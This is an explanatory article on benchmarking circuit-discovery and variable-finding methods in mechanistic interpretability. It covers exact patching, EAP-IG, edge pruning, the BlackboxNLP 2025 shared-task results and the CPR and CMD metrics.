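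### How an estimate can beat the exact score

Exact patching gives the true effect of replacing one edge while all the others stay intact. Testing a circuit involves replacing most of the edges at once, so single-edge effects can be the wrong measure for ranking edges.

For example, a circuit could combine an OR gate over inputs A and B with an independent third input C, so that its output is min(1, A + B) + 0.3 × C. All three inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

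| Input | Exact effect of replacing it alone | Gradient averaged over blends | Output if it is the only input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Replacing A alone changes nothing, because B is still 1. Blending the prompts moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient for A is 1 over the first half of the blend, until the gate is full, and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. A researcher who could keep only one input would choose C from the exact scores and get 0.3, or A from the averaged gradients and get 1. But a researcher who could keep two would choose A and B from the averaged gradients and get 1, although A and C give 1.3.

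Mueller and colleagues mention this limit of single-edge scores, and add that they ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow. Neither point fully explains the result on the known circuit. A score of 0.28 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so exact patching ranked most of the circuit's edges below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about as good as the gradient methods. Many edges in the circuit may have had negative effects, and the ranking may have taken account of the sign. Interactions also can't fully explain the result, because the learned mask considers all the edges together and still did not come first.

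### Edge pruning with a head start

The benchmark became a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list these CPR scores for name completion, where higher is better:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
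| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 2.37 | 1.71 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 |

The last two rows come from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They ranked the edges in each layer by the size of their EAP-IG scores, used the ranks to set each edge's initial chance of staying in the circuit, and trained the mask for 1,000 steps. Because a mask value shows how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts, they took the sign from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient of the trained mask. The ensemble averages these scores with those of three kinds of attribution patching.

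The table probably mixes scores from two test sets, which makes training seem to improve on both patching and gradient estimates in both models. Arad and colleagues label every figure as coming from the private test set, which entrants can't see. But Mondorf and colleagues give 1.85 for GPT-2 and 1.63 for Qwen as EAP-IG's scores on the public test set, and list 1.89 and 1.73 for the private one. On the private set, edge pruning clearly beat EAP-IG in GPT-2 (2.37 against 1.89) but not in Qwen (1.71 against 1.73), while the ensemble beat EAP-IG in both.

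The figures for exact patching probably come from the public set as well, because the other baselines in the competition report match those in the original benchmark. On that set, edge pruning scored 2.22 in GPT-2 and the ensemble scored 2.23, both slightly below exact patching's 2.30. Mondorf and colleagues could not precisely reproduce the baselines there, so small differences mean little. The trained methods and exact patching therefore seem about equal in GPT-2, but exact patching appears to fall well behind in Qwen.

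Results in GPT-2 are also a poor predictor of results in other models. Another entry, which scores whole paths from input to output, reached 2.24 in GPT-2 but only 0.35 in Qwen.

### What the scores reward

A circuit that behaved exactly like the model would have a CPR of about 1, so all the scores in the last table come from circuits that give the right name a larger logit advantage than the model does. The full model always contributes 0.25 to the area, so for the ensemble to reach 2.43, the smaller circuits must have averaged nearly three times the model's logit difference (measured from the fully corrupted model). Circuits can do this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, even though these are part of how the model works.

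The advantage disappears on CMD, which is the better measure of accuracy. In GPT-2, exact patching scored 0.02, while EAP-IG, edge pruning and the ensemble each scored 0.03. In Qwen, those three each scored 0.02.

The two scores can't come from the same circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means that the curve lies at least 1.43 above the line f = 1 on average, so those circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43. The ensemble's CMD of 0.03 must come from other circuits built from the same edge scores, presumably by ranking edges by absolute value.

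Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. The area is measured on a linear scale from 0% to 100% of the edges, and the benchmark tests only ten sizes, so the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges determine 60% of the score. All the circuits with 5% or fewer together determine about 7%. Bhaskar and colleagues found their largest gains with 1% to 4% of the edges, where even a big improvement would hardly change CMD or CPR. This may be the main reason learned masks look much better in the papers that introduced them than in the benchmark. Comparing edge pruning with EAP-IG at those small sizes, on several models, would be more useful to researchers who want a circuit they can read.

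The competition was small. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and many combinations of model and task have no result. Mondorf and colleagues chose their training settings to maximise CPR minus CMD on validation data. This is legitimate in a competition, but it gives their method an advantage over baselines that were not tuned this way. Arad and colleagues did not compare how much compute the methods used.

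Every circuit score relies on patching, since it measures how the model behaves when corrupted activations replace everything outside the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can do well on this test and still misrepresent how the intact model works. The model with a known circuit offers a more independent check, but it is only one model, and it was specially trained.

### Finding variables instead of circuits

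The benchmark's other track tests methods, including DAS, that look for a variable inside an activation. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is D, the fourth choice, in the base prompt, and R, the second choice, in a source prompt that uses the letters Q, R, S and T. Swapping in only the source prompt's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer R.

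The table shows how often Gemma-2 gave the predicted answer on the colour questions. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What is swapped | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 44% (77%) | 61% (100%) |
| Single dimensions chosen by a learned mask | 63% (84%) | 84% (99%) |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by a learned mask | 51% (65%) | 73% (90%) |
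| Directions learned by DAS | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) |

At the best layer, ordinary patching of the whole vector transfers the letter perfectly, so a learned direction cannot improve on it. DAS helps when the activation also holds something the researcher wants to leave unchanged, as with the position. DAS had the best average on most of the variables tested, while autoencoder features were no better than single dimensions. An exception was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, where DAS reached 35% at its best layer in Gemma-2 and a mask over single dimensions reached 43%.

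In the competition, one team raised scores further by adding non-linear functions to DAS during training. Average accuracy on the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps have this problem.

### Would the same method find the same circuit again?

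A benchmark score applies to the circuits found with one set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats such a circuit as an estimate. Researchers measure each edge's effect on a sample of prompts, average the results, and use a rule to choose which edges to keep. The resulting circuit depends on the prompts, their corrupted versions and the rule as well as on the model, but researchers seldom report how much it would change if they repeated the process.

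Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts. The average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.2 / √100 = 0.02, as large as the effect, and about one in six samples of that size would wrongly show the edge hurting the task. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.002 and the sign is clear. Methods fast enough to use more prompts therefore have an advantage that is separate from how accurately they measure the edge's effect on each prompt.

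One team in the competition resampled the training prompts, recalculated the EAP-IG scores each time and removed edges whose sign kept changing. Combined with two changes to how edges were selected, this gave some of the best CMD scores on name completion. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the combination had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

Training a mask also introduces variation from the mask's random starting values. Bhaskar and colleagues found that circuits from different starting values had very similar sizes and faithfulness, but that doesn't show the circuits contained the same edges.

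*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a graph neural network on models whose circuits are known, then applies it to new models and tasks without running a new search. The results are preliminary and don't show that it beats methods that search each case separately. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks, including Mueller's, test whether a method finds the right components, not whether anyone can explain what those components do. It proposes a benchmark for explaining components, which still depends largely on human analysis.
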